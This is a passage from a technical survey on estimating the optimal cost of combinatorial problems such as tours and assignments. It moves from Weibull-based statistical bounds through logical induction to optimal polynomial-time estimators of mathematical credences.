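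McRoberts (1971), in *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems*, used the Weibull distribution in this way to decide whether to keep running a heuristic. Dannenbring (1977), in *Procedures for Estimating Optimal Solution Values for Large Combinatorial Problems*, tested several estimates of the optimal cost on the problem of ordering jobs that pass through the same series of machines. According to a Finnish thesis on heuristics, Mäkelä's *Suunnistusongelma ja heurististen ratkaisujen empiirinen arviointi* (2024), one of the estimates Dannenbring recommended is twice the lowest result minus the second lowest.

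Suppose ten runs give tours of 503, 506, 509, 511, 514, 516, 519, 523, 528 and 537 km. Dannenbring's formula puts the optimum at 2 × 503 − 506 = 500 km. Rardin and Uzsoy give a simple estimate of the Weibull end point, where z₁ and z₂ are the two lowest results and zₙ is the highest:

$$\hat a=\frac{z_1z_n-z_2^2}{z_1+z_n-2z_2}$$

For the ten runs this is 502.7 km, just below the best tour found.

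Golden and Alt (1979), in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems*, added a confidence interval. A Weibull variable exceeds a + b with probability 1/e, so all n results exceed it with probability e^(−n). In their version of the method, Rardin and Uzsoy estimate b as the distance from the estimated end point to the result about 63% of the way up the list. In the example, this is 519 − 502.7, or 16.3 km. Subtracting this distance from the estimated end point gives a lower limit of 486.4 km, with a nominal confidence of 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%.

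That figure depends on the runs being independent. If eight of the ten runs were copies of the other two, the figure would drop to 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

### Tests on tours and layouts

Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, defines a *statistical lower bound* as a number that lies at or below the optimal cost with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. He compared several such bounds on two hard problems, the travelling salesman problem and the quadratic assignment problem. The quadratic assignment problem places facilities on sites when the cost depends on the distance and the traffic between every pair of facilities.

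Rardin and Uzsoy report that the estimates for tours were good and the intervals always contained the true optimum, but that the results for quadratic assignment were somewhat less satisfactory. Derigs himself concluded that the bounds were highly useful for quadratic assignment, and that simple formulas did about as well there as a full maximum-likelihood fit. Both assessments can be right, because proved bounds for quadratic assignment tend to be weak, which makes even a rough estimate more valuable.

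Derigs also considered using statistical bounds in branch and bound to discard groups of candidates that probably don't contain the optimum. The search then no longer proves that its answer is optimal, and the errors can accumulate. If the group that contains the optimum has to pass 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of wrongly discarding it, the search loses the optimum 64% of the time.

Rardin and Uzsoy found both good and bad estimates in their own scheduling example, and regard the method as promising work in progress. Giddings (2002) saw a more basic problem, which was that researchers had no common framework for comparing the many statistical methods proposed for judging heuristics. Her *A unified approach to statistical quality assessment in heuristic combinatorial optimization* proposes a probability model that covers any randomised heuristic.

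Later results are more encouraging. In *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, Carling and Meng (2015) tested statistical bounds on 40 facility-location problems with known optima. They found the bounds reliable, and much more efficient than proved ones, as long as the heuristic's results were close to the optimum. Carling and Meng's measure of closeness, as Mäkelä describes it, is the standard deviation of the results divided by the estimated optimum. However, this measures how close the results are to each other, and they can be very close even if every run gets stuck about 5% above the optimum.

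### Where the Weibull assumptions fail

Completely random candidates satisfy the independence assumption best, but their costs are usually much too high to be informative. In a random 30-by-30 table with a mean cost of 60, a random assignment costs about 1,800, and the best of a million random assignments costs about 630. The optimum costs about 97, so the fitted curve would have to extend far below the lowest cost in the data.

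Good heuristics get much closer to the optimum, but Mäkelä notes that anything stronger than random sampling has been shown to bias the results. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* (1981) recommends heuristics of intermediate power for this method, for both theoretical and practical reasons. It also deletes repeated results before fitting the curve, to handle the discreteness of costs.

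Local search often returns exactly the same value twice, which sampling from a continuous distribution would never do. If the two lowest results are equal, Dannenbring's formula and Rardin and Uzsoy's both estimate the optimum as that value. This is correct if the repeated tour is the optimum, but a mediocre tour with a large region of attraction would also be found twice. Deleting the repeats avoids this mistake but discards the evidence that Boender and Rinnooy Kan rely on.

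A Weibull distribution requires not only a lowest possible cost but also that the chance of a result near the minimum shrinks like a power of the distance from it. *SCORE* (2026), which estimates the worst case of a control system from samples, supports this assumption by analysing the shape of a continuous function near its peaks. Around a smooth, rounded peak in d dimensions, the volume of points within a small height h of the top grows as h^(d/2), a power of the required kind. Tours have no such geometry, so an isolated tour of 480 km that the search finds once in a million runs would leave no trace in the ten results above.

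### From confidence to credence

A 95% lower confidence limit comes from a procedure that puts the limit below the optimum for 95% of possible sets of runs. It does not give a 95% probability that the optimum of this instance lies above the limit, because the optimum is fixed and only the runs are random. Getting a credence requires a prior for the optimal cost.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose c is 1 and b is known to be 16 km, so that each result exceeds the optimum by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 16 km. The lowest of ten results then exceeds it by 1.6 km on average, and the 95% lower limit is 503 − 1.6 × ln 20, or 498.2 km. With a flat prior for the optimal cost, her credence that the optimum lies below 498.2 km is exactly 5%. If a study of similar instances had instead led her to expect an optimum of 490 km, with a standard deviation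 of 5 km, her credence after the same ten runs would be 23%.

Her credence in a tour shorter than 500 km is 15% with the flat prior and 43% with the other. If a relaxation then proves that no tour is that short, both figures drop to zero, and the optimum must lie between 500 and 503 km. Rardin and Uzsoy point out that when a bound is far below the best solution found, one can't tell whether the solution is poor or the bound is loose. The statistical estimate can help to distinguish the two if its assumptions hold.

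Cacciari (2025), in *A thrust to trust minimum thrust*, applied this kind of Bayesian analysis to a problem in particle physics. Thrust measures how closely the particles from a collision line up, and he wanted to find its minimum for N particles. He ran random search methods up to 1,000 times for each N and fitted a Weibull distribution to the results. For 13 and 14 particles, the fitted end point was slightly above the lowest thrust already found, so it can't be the true minimum.

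Cacciari then added a prior that allowed only end points beyond the best value found. This ruled out such impossible estimates, but he set its width from the same runs, so the prior was not a belief held in advance. He reports that reasonable changes to the priors made little difference. He also acknowledges that the runs may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because many runs could end in the same few deep local optima.

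For nine particles, 12 of 500 runs reached the same best value, 0.48343, on a scale where higher means lower thrust. Repeats like these suggest that the search has found the true optimum, but the Bayesian analysis gave a 68% interval from 0.48353 to 0.48363, entirely above the best value found. Cacciari considers the case ambiguous. His prior spreads its probability continuously over values above the best one found, so it assigns zero probability to the search having already succeeded, and no number of repeats could change that.

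## Logical induction applied to optimisation questions

The methods based on ensembles, partial computations and repeated runs each work for one kind of question, and each needs someone to choose the instances or the curve it uses. A more ambitious plan is to give a credence to every mathematical sentence at once. A method that did this well would cover optimisation as a special case, because "BAC is the optimum of the workers' table" and "the shortest tour in instance 500 uses the shortest leg" are both mathematical sentences.

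### Fixed priors over sentences

Abram Demski proposed a prior of this kind in 2012. His procedure draws sentences at random, short ones more often than long ones, and keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. No program can always tell whether two sentences conflict, but a program's estimates can approach the prior as it spends longer searching for contradictions.

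Marcus Hutter and colleagues set a stronger requirement in 2013. Under their distribution, someone who sees more and more instances of a general claim confirmed, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", approaches certainty about the claim as the confirmed instances approach all of them. Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate this distribution, a drawback that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016).

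Being right eventually is a very weak requirement for optimisation questions, because a finite calculation always settles them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that starts every sentence at probability 0, lists proofs one after another, and raises a sentence to 1 when it reaches a proof of it. This program is eventually right about every provable sentence. But until it solves a 100-city instance, it gives probability 0 both to the claim that the optimal tour includes the shortest leg and to the claim that it doesn't.

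### A retracted proposal

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the blogger cousin_it (2018) proposed using the universal prior to assign credences to mathematical sentences before they are proved or refuted. The *universal prior* predicts a sequence of bits by mixing all the programs that could have produced it, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The proposal numbers the sentences of arithmetic and sets bit N to 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A slow search for proofs reveals some of the bits, and one updates the prior on each. Since the prior should pick up any computable regularity, cousin_it expected it to give sensible credences for sentences long before the search settled them.

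In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorem supported this. A known result covered simple patterns, such as every even-numbered bit being 1. For cases where one unrevealed bit always equals another, researchers had proved that the prior predicts the later bit given every bit before it, but not that it gives the two bits equal credence in advance.

cousin_it withdrew the claim and added a counterexample to the intuition behind it. Suppose a prior is split evenly between two hypotheses. Under one, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random, and under the other it is the reverse. If every bit is in fact 0, each odd bit halves the odds on the first hypothesis and each even bit doubles them again. The credence that all even bits are 0 therefore moves between 1/2 and 1/3 for ever, although the claim is true and started at 1/2. This is a toy prior, and cousin_it would have been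 surprised to see the universal prior go wrong in the same way with computable hypotheses, but could not prove that it doesn't.

Scott Garrabrant, replying to the same post, described a failure that certainly can happen to a mixture. In an optimisation version of his example, the even bits answer assignment questions, which follow a learnable pattern, and the odd bits answer tour questions, which may not. Suppose one hypothesis in the mixture gives probability 1 to every correct tour answer. It gains weight with each of them, and can then give a correct assignment answer a probability of only 10% without losing its influence for long. That mistake cuts its weight by a factor of 10, which it recovers after four more tour answers if the other hypotheses give each of those a probability of 1/2. It can repeat this forever, so the mixture never settles on the assignment pattern. This happens because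 the weight of each hypothesis depends on its predictions for both kinds of question.

Wei Dai raised the more practical objection that a very short program could search through all proofs up to some enormous length and print the answers. It would fit the revealed bits perfectly, so programs like it would end up with nearly all the weight. For tours, the corresponding program is "try every tour and report the shortest". Its predictions are perfect, but computing each one takes as long as solving the instance. cousin_it suggested penalising slow programs as well as long ones, though nobody in the discussion showed that a predictor with this penalty would learn the patterns in time.

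### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues start from bets instead of a prior. They treat each sentence as a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every sentence, which is her credence in it, and must buy or sell at that price.

A *deductive process* is a program that supplies the answers by outputting a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. If the proof that a 30-city tour is optimal has to record 10¹² steps of the standard exact method, this process will not output the result before day 10¹².

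The bets come from *traders*. A trader is a program that produces an order each day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one", where the amounts may depend on all the prices so far, including today's. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time it takes to write its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts must also change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 1/2, buy it at any price below 1/2 and sell it at any other. No price would stop it from trading, and it would always buy when the sentence is true and sell when it is false. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between.

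On any day, some worlds are still *plausible*. These are the ways of marking sentences true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything published so far. They need not respect arithmetic. A world in which CAB is the optimum of the workers' table remains plausible until the process has published enough of the sums. If Tᵢ is a trader's order on day i, including the money paid or received, its net worth in world W on day n is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). The trader *exploits* the market if the set

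$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\ \text{plausible on day } n\Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "BAC is the optimum" stayed at 1/6 for ever, and the process published the proof on day 60. A trader that bought one share a day would have spent 10 by then, and its 60 shares would be worth 60. It would gain another 5/6 on every later share, so the trader would exploit the market. The bookie who has done the sums and buys a single BAC ticket from the woman gains only once. The criterion permits one-off losses like hers, so unlike the classical betting argument, it does not require logical omniscience.

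A trader, like the bookie with the six tickets, can also profit without knowing which assignment is best. If the six prices kept adding up to 0.9 after the process had established that exactly one assignment is optimal, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share of each.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that meet the criterion. Each day n, their algorithm goes through these steps:

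1. List pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair gives an efficiently computable trader, because the algorithm stops the program when its time is up. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.
2. Run each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world.
3. Add up the orders, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is the order of one large combined trader.
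4. Search for prices at which this combined order gains at most 2^(−n) in any world, and post them.

Such prices always exist. Let T(p) be the number of shares of each sentence that the combined trader would buy at prices p, counting sales as negative, and adjust the prices by the rule

$$p\ \mapsto\ \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p+T(p))\big)$$

Because T is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys a share only if it costs 1 and sells one only if it costs 0, so it can't gain from either trade. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

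Suppose only two traders care about a certain sentence. One buys 0.5 − p shares at price p, so it sells when the price is above 0.5, and the other buys 0.2 − p. If neither is short of money, their weights over all budgets add up to 1/2 and 1/4. The combined order is zero when

$$\tfrac12(0.5-p)+\tfrac14(0.2-p)=0$$

which gives a price of 0.4. A trader that keeps losing has less and less left to bet, so its influence on the price shrinks.

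The combined trader gains less than 1 over all days, because its daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose some trader could exploit the market. One of its budgeted versions would also exploit it, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains. All the other budgeted traders together can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b), which is 2. The combined trader would therefore gain without limit, which contradicts the bound of 1.

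### What the prices learn

Several theorems hold for any algorithm whose prices satisfy the criterion. In the results below, Pₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n, and the theory behind the deductive process is assumed to be consistent.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever without risking more than the cost of one share. The limits satisfy the laws of probability, so the limiting price of every theorem is 1.

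*Timely learning* means that if an efficiently computable sequence φ₁, φ₂, … (one whose sentences are quick to write down) consists entirely of theorems, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The 500th sentence may have a price close to 1 on day 500 even if the process can't confirm it until day 10¹². This doesn't require a proof of the general pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

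*Logical relations.* If exactly one of k sentences is true for each n, and the k sequences are efficiently computable, the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1. For a tour, three such sentences could be that it joins the first city to both, only one or neither of its two nearest neighbours. The theorem assumes a fixed k, so it doesn't directly cover the n jobs that a worker might get in a table whose size n grows.

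*Calibration.* Take a sequence of sentences that can each be proved or refuted, and look only at the days on which the price is between, say, 0.75 and 0.85. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them settles to a limit, the limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. More generally, let Tᵢ now be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, and let a *weighting* w pick out days by giving each a weight from 0 to 1, with an infinite total. The average bias on those days is

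$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i)-T_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

If this average converges, it converges to 0, provided that an efficient method computes the weights. The weights may depend continuously on the prices.

A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every weighting of this kind. This means no efficient method can pick out days on which the sentences are true more or less often than usual. If such a sequence is efficiently computable and each sentence in it can be proved or refuted, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. If the price repeatedly rose above p + 0.1, a trader could profit by selling on those days, because the sentences would still be true only a fraction p of the time.

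### The cheapest link in an assignment

These theorems give different results for assignments and tours. Suppose a fixed program quickly writes out, for each n, a table of the costs of assigning n workers to n jobs. Let φₙ be the sentence "the cheapest entry in the n-th table belongs to the optimal assignment", with some fixed rule for breaking ties.

If the costs behave like independent exponential draws, φₙ should be true for about half of the large tables. Aldous's formula gives a probability of 1/2 for an entry with a scaled cost of 0, and the smallest of n² entries has a scaled cost very close to 0. Someone who relied only on this model would give every φₙ a credence of about 1/2.

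A trader can do better, because the Hungarian algorithm solves the n-th table in roughly n³ steps. Let σₙ be φₙ if the entry is in the optimum, and "not φₙ" if it isn't. A program can compute σₙ in polynomial time, so σ₁, σ₂, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. By timely learning, Pₙ(σₙ) tends to 1. The prices of φₙ and "not φₙ" add to about 1, so the price of φₙ approaches 1 on the tables where it is true and 0 on those where it is false.

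The proof uses a trader that solves each table and buys a share of σₙ if the price is below 0.99. The trader then waits for the process to publish the answer before trading again, so it never has more than one share at risk. If the price were below 0.99 on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least 0.01 infinitely many times. The proof needs no assumption about hardness.

An algorithm without a guarantee could be just as useful to a trader. If a fast heuristic happens to find the optimum of every instance the program generates, its answers also form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. The prices will come to agree with the heuristic's answers even if nobody proves that it always works.

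### The cheapest link in a tour

Now let φₙ be "the shortest leg in the n-th instance belongs to the shortest tour", where the n-th instance has n cities. Each φₙ is either true or false, and the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove it. But no known method is guaranteed to decide φₙ in polynomial time, so the argument for assignments doesn't apply.

Suppose the shortest leg belongs to the optimum in 80% of these instances in the long run. (The figures here and in the next paragraph are invented.) If the sequence is pseudorandom with that frequency, the prices provably tend to 0.8. Pseudorandomness is an assumption about hardness, and a much stronger one than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It implies that no fast method can even tell which of these instances are more likely to have the shortest leg in the optimum, whereas P ≠ NP implies only that no fast method solves every instance.

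In that form, the claim is probably false. A quick local search produces a fairly good tour, and the shortest leg is more likely to be in the optimal tour if it is in the quick one. Suppose the quick tour includes the leg in three-quarters of the instances, and the optimal tour includes it in 95% of those and 35% of the rest. A trader that runs the local search could then profit if the price were 0.8 every day.

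A more general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues allows the frequency pₙ to vary from day to day, as long as an efficient method can compute it, possibly with the help of the prices. If no efficient weighting reveals any remaining bias relative to pₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ tends to 0. In the example, the price would approach 0.95 when the quick tour includes the leg and 0.35 when it doesn't. If someone found a better heuristic, the assumption would fail for these values of pₙ, and the prices would have to follow the better heuristic.

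The general theorem also applies to answers that come in batches. Suppose the program generates 1 instance, then 10, then 100, and so on. Each batch consists of slight variations on one map, so φₙ is true for the whole batch or for none of it. If the maps are unpredictable and both answers are equally common, the right price is 1/2. Yet the share of true sentences never settles, because each new batch is more than nine times as large as all the earlier ones together. The theorem therefore covers only *patient* weightings, which place a bounded total weight on new instances before earlier answers are due.

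The assumption must also hold for traders that read the prices. The algorithm that sets the prices runs for much longer than any trader can, so its prices might contain information about the optimum that no trader could work out alone. A proof that tours are hard for polynomial-time programs would not rule this out.

| Claim about the cheapest link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| For assignments, the price approaches 1 or 0, whichever is right | Theorem, using the Hungarian algorithm |
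| For tours, the prices of φₙ and "not φₙ" add up to about 1 | Theorem |
| For tours, φₙ is true about 80% of the time when its price is about 0.8, if that share settles | Theorem |
| For tours, the price approaches the frequency pₙ | Theorem, plus the assumption that no efficient method improves on pₙ |

If P = NP, the tour question can be answered in polynomial time, and its prices approach 1 or 0 as well. The inductor needs no input specifying which of these situations holds.

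A related theorem about bias needs no assumption about hardness, but it requires prompt feedback. It applies to a set of instances if each answer can be computed before the next price in the set is due. The standard exact method takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, so if the first instance in the set has 10 cities, the second must have about 102,400, and the number of cities in the third would have about 30,800 digits.

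### Guarantees without a date

All of these results concern what happens as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by checking whether its price was within each margin of 1 after the computed day. This argument depends on sentences that may be neither provable nor refutable, so it leaves open whether such days can be computed for optimisation questions, but the theorems don't provide a way to compute them.

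In the algorithm itself, the delay depends on how it orders the traders. If it lists them by length, a trader that runs the Hungarian algorithm and takes 1,000 bits to write down could be around number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on the list, so it would not start trading until about day 10³⁰¹. Putting useful traders near the front avoids this, and the theorems hold for any order, but someone then has to decide which traders are likely to be useful. Kosoy remarked in the 2018 discussion that an inductor depends on a collection of traders plus something like a prior over them.

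The running time is even more discouraging. To check a single list of prices, the algorithm as described tries every way of marking the traded sentences true or false, which is about 10³⁰ cases for 100 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that stricter limits on the traders would give a faster but less capable inductor. For example, traders with only about n² steps could not run the Hungarian algorithm on the n-th table, but they could still run a few rounds of belief propagation, which is enough to get most rows right on large random tables.

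The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing to someone with only one instance to solve. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days to anything we like, so the criterion allows any credence about a particular 30-city tour. It even allows every price on day 30 to be 0. The best reply is that each question belongs to many sequences. The dispatcher's instance, for example, belongs to the sequence of all 30-city instances and to the sequence of all instances with her depot. The prices must eventually become reasonable along every such sequence that a fast program can list. A mistake about one type of question is therefore unlikely to last, but the criterion sets no limit on how long it could take to correct.

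Her instances also fit the theorems poorly because they come from customers' orders, which no program can generate in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that an inductor could have access to a source of randomness, but they don't develop the idea.

Very small probabilities are another difficulty, because the theorems control the difference between a price and the right frequency, not their ratio. A random assignment of 30 workers to 30 jobs has about a 4 × 10⁻³³ chance of being the optimum. A price of 0.001 would be within 0.001 of that probability but more than 10²⁹ times too high. The theorems are therefore much more informative about single links in a tour, or a short list of broad possibilities, than about complete tours or assignments.

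### Conditioning and learning

A logical inductor learns through trading rather than by Bayes' rule. When the deductive process publishes a theorem, some traders gain and others lose, and the next day's prices reflect their new budgets. Nobody has to specify how likely a heuristic would be to pick a certain leg if that leg were in the optimum, because a trader can bet on the heuristic's picks based on how often they have been right.

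One can still define the conditional credence of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early on, this ratio can exceed 100%. If the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.12 and that of ψ is only 0.01, for example, the ratio is 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 100%. They prove that the resulting conditional prices nevertheless form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. All the theorems about logical inductors therefore apply to the conditional prices, which come to respect the new axiom in the long run.

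In the limit, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list. By contrast, if one conditions the universal prior on more and more axioms of arithmetic, their joint probability shrinks towards zero, and the conditional probabilities may be poorly behaved.

### Attention, analogy and later versions

In a comment on Yuan's article, David Corfield doubted that the theory captures what makes a mathematician confident in a particular conjecture, which is often an analogy with something already established. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's developers, replied that an inductor does learn some analogies. If two efficiently computable sequences are hard to decide but usually have the same answers, their prices approach each other, except where something else predicts the differences. Mike Shulman responded that few of the analogies mathematicians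 use are between two matching lists. Optimisation may suit this kind of analogy better than most subjects, because one can often match each instance of a problem with an instance of a simpler one.

An inductor also has no way to direct its computation toward the question someone needs answered, so the dispatcher can't have it spend the next hour on today's routes. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and list targeted, efficient reasoning among the goals they did not meet.

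Garrabrant noted in 2018 that the framework of testing many fast strategies works for sequences of bits as well as for logic, and with any collection of hypotheses. Kosoy had developed a similar forecasting method in 2017, in which each hypothesis may describe only part of the data. Its forecasts come to agree with any true hypothesis in the collection, even if the rest of the data follows no pattern the method can learn.

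In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer applied a similar criterion to decisions. Their agent faces a series of problems, which may include planning problems too hard to solve. Efficient strategies each recommend an option and predict its reward, and the agent must keep testing each strategy and follow those whose options deliver the predicted rewards. If the reward from an option is pseudorandom, the agent learns to value the option at its average reward. A dispatcher who followed this rule would need only a record of how well each routing method had delivered its predicted results, not a credence for every sentence about her routes. But this guarantee also holds only in the long run.

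## The best estimate a fast algorithm can give

The theorems about logical inductors apply only in the long run, and they put no useful limit on how long the prices take to compute. Another approach starts by fixing a time limit. A credence counts as right if it comes from a method that does at least as well on average as any other method within that limit.

### Seeing only the rank

Suppose a predictor is given only an entry's rank in its row of a large random cost table, and must give a probability that the optimum includes the entry. Half the questions are about the smallest entry in a row and half about the second smallest. Aldous's theorem gives true rates of 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

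One can grade an answer q by its squared error, (q − f)², where f is 1 if the optimum includes the entry and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of such entries are in the optimum, the average error is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the estimate. Estimating 3/8 for both ranks gives a mean squared error of 0.234, and estimating 1/2 for the smallest entry and 1/4 for the second smallest reduces it to 0.219. No rule based only on rank can do better, because these estimates make the second term zero for both ranks.

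A predictor that also uses the other entries in the column can improve on this slightly. In a large random table, about half of the entries that are smallest in their row are also smallest in their column. Averaging Aldous's formula over the possible values of an entry shows that the optimum includes about 58% of these, compared with 42% of the other row minima.

| What the predictor may use | Mean squared error |
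|---|---|
| Nothing about the entry | 0.234 |
| Its rank in the row | 0.219 |
| Its rank, and for row minima whether they are also column minima | 0.216 |
| Enough time to solve the table | 0 |

A predictor with enough time to run the Hungarian algorithm can answer 0 or 1 and always be right. The right credence in an entry could therefore be 1/2 for a predictor with time only to sort the row, 0.42 for one that also checks the column, and 1 for one that can solve the whole table.

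### From limited sight to limited time

Kosoy and Appel (2020), in *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators*, limit how long a predictor may compute instead of what it may see. MIRI announced an earlier version in *New paper* (2016) as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty. An approximation algorithm normally returns a tour that is nearly as short as possible. Kosoy and Appel extend the idea to yes-or-no questions, where the approximation is a probability.

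Their setting has three parts: a probability distribution over instances for each size n, a bounded function f that gives the right answer for each instance, and an estimator P. For example, f could be 1 if the shortest leg belongs to the shortest tour and 0 otherwise. P is a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It may use random bits and read an *advice string*, a short text that can depend on n but not on the instance.

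P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if every rival Q with the same resources satisfies

$$E\big[(P-f)^2\big]\ \le\ E\big[(Q-f)^2\big]+\varepsilon(n)$$

where the average is over the instances of size n and any random bits, and ε(n) is negligible. In the strictest version, this means that ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n^d for every d. Some allowance of this kind is necessary, because a rival can always store the answers to any finite number of instances.

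The optimal estimate can be 1/2 even when the data determine the answer, as an example from cryptography shows. Suppose g is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. A fast program is given g(x) and a second string y of random bits, and must estimate the probability that the bits of x in the positions where y has a 1 add up to an odd number. If x is 10110 and y is 01100, those bits are 0 and 1, so the sum is odd. Since g is one-to-one, g(x) determines x and therefore the answer. But Kosoy and Appel show, using a standard theorem of cryptography, that answering 1/2 every time is optimal. Nobody has proved that functions like g exist, though most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

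### Errors that no fast program can correct

An optimal estimator's errors must have no pattern that a fast program could use to correct them. Kosoy and Appel express this as an *orthogonality condition*. For every bounded S that a fast program can compute from the instance x and the estimate P(x),

$$E\big[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))\big]\approx 0$$

The name comes from geometry. If we treat functions as vectors, the fast estimators behave roughly like a flat plane, f is a point off the plane, and P is the point on the plane nearest to f. The line from P to f is then perpendicular to the plane.

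To see why this holds, suppose the average in the condition is c instead of 0. A rival can then use P − tS, which reduces the mean squared error by

$$2tc-t^2E[S^2]$$

The best choice of t is c/E[S²], which gives a reduction of c²/E[S²]. This reduction is at most ε, because no rival can beat P by more than ε, so c can't be much larger than the square root of ε. Conversely, every estimator that satisfies the condition is optimal.

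In the rank example, suppose the rule answers 3/8 both times, and S is 1 for the cheapest entry and −1 for the second cheapest. The average, and therefore t, is −1/8, so the corrected answers are 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 and 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. This correction reduces the error by 1/64, from 0.234 to 0.219.

A definition from work on machine learning leads to almost the same condition. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a test program sees an instance with either its real outcome or an outcome drawn at random with the predicted probability. The predictor is acceptable if no program in a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones by more than ε. If A(x, 1) and A(x, 0) are the probabilities that the program says "real" when it sees each outcome, the gap between the two cases is

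$$E\big[(f(x)-P(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\big]$$

Apart from the sign, this is the orthogonality condition with S equal to the difference between the two A's. In the basic version in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), the test program takes only the instance and the outcome as input, while other versions also let it use the predictor.

### Approximate laws of probability

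Several familiar laws follow, each with a small error. One is calibration. Suppose the estimator answers between 0.7 and 0.8 on a share α of the instances. The proportion of these with the answer yes must then lie between

$$0.7-\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8+\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$$

for some negligible ε. If ε is 0.0001 and such answers make up 1% of the total, the range is 0.6 to 0.9. The guarantee is weaker for answers that the estimator rarely gives.

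If P₁ and P₂ are optimal estimates for two questions about the same instances, P₁ + P₂ is an optimal estimate of the sum of the two answers. For example, if exactly one of three statements about a tour is true, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate of the number 1, and so is the constant 1.

Two optimal estimators for the same problem can differ only slightly on average. If they differed a lot, the average of their answers would have a lower error than at least one of them, by a quarter of their mean squared difference or more. The three estimates therefore add up to nearly 1 on most instances, even if three separate programs calculate them.

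For conditional probability, let M be 1 if the shortest tour uses a certain leg and 0 otherwise, and let L be the same for a second leg. Suppose the optimal estimate is 0.3 for M and 0.24 for both legs together. The estimate for L given M is then 0.24/0.3, or 0.8. To check that this ratio is optimal on the instances where M is 1, one needs

$$E\left[M\left(\frac{P_{LM}}{P_M}-L\right)S\right]\approx 0$$

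for every fast S. Orthogonality allows one to replace the first M with P_M, because everything it multiplies is fast to compute. That leaves E[(P_LM − LM)S], which is close to 0 because P_LM is optimal. The argument fails if P_M can be extremely small, since the ratio may then be huge.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that if P_M is never too small, the estimate for L given M is nearly unique even on instances where M is false. A fast program can't reliably distinguish those instances from the ones where M is true, so it can't treat them differently. This gives a meaning to "if the shortest tour had used this leg" for an instance whose shortest tour doesn't use it. It also partly resolves the earlier difficulty about what a heuristic would have returned if another candidate had been the best. It doesn't help with the workers' table, because simple arithmetic shows that CAB isn't optimal there,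 so a fast estimator can give "CAB is the optimum" a probability of zero.

### When an optimal estimator exists

With advice strings, an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this type. For example, the advice can specify a short program that does especially well on instances of the current size. But finding that program may take an enormous amount of computation, and for some problems no program can compute the advice. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of advice as slow preparation for an estimator that then runs quickly. Random bits add no power if enough advice is available, because the advice can include whichever random string works best.

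These theorems also use "negligible" in a looser sense. The excess error may be large over some range of sizes or time limits, as long as it becomes small on average. The average gives the range from a thousand to a million the same weight as the range from a million to a trillion, so an optimal estimator can do badly over a very long range.

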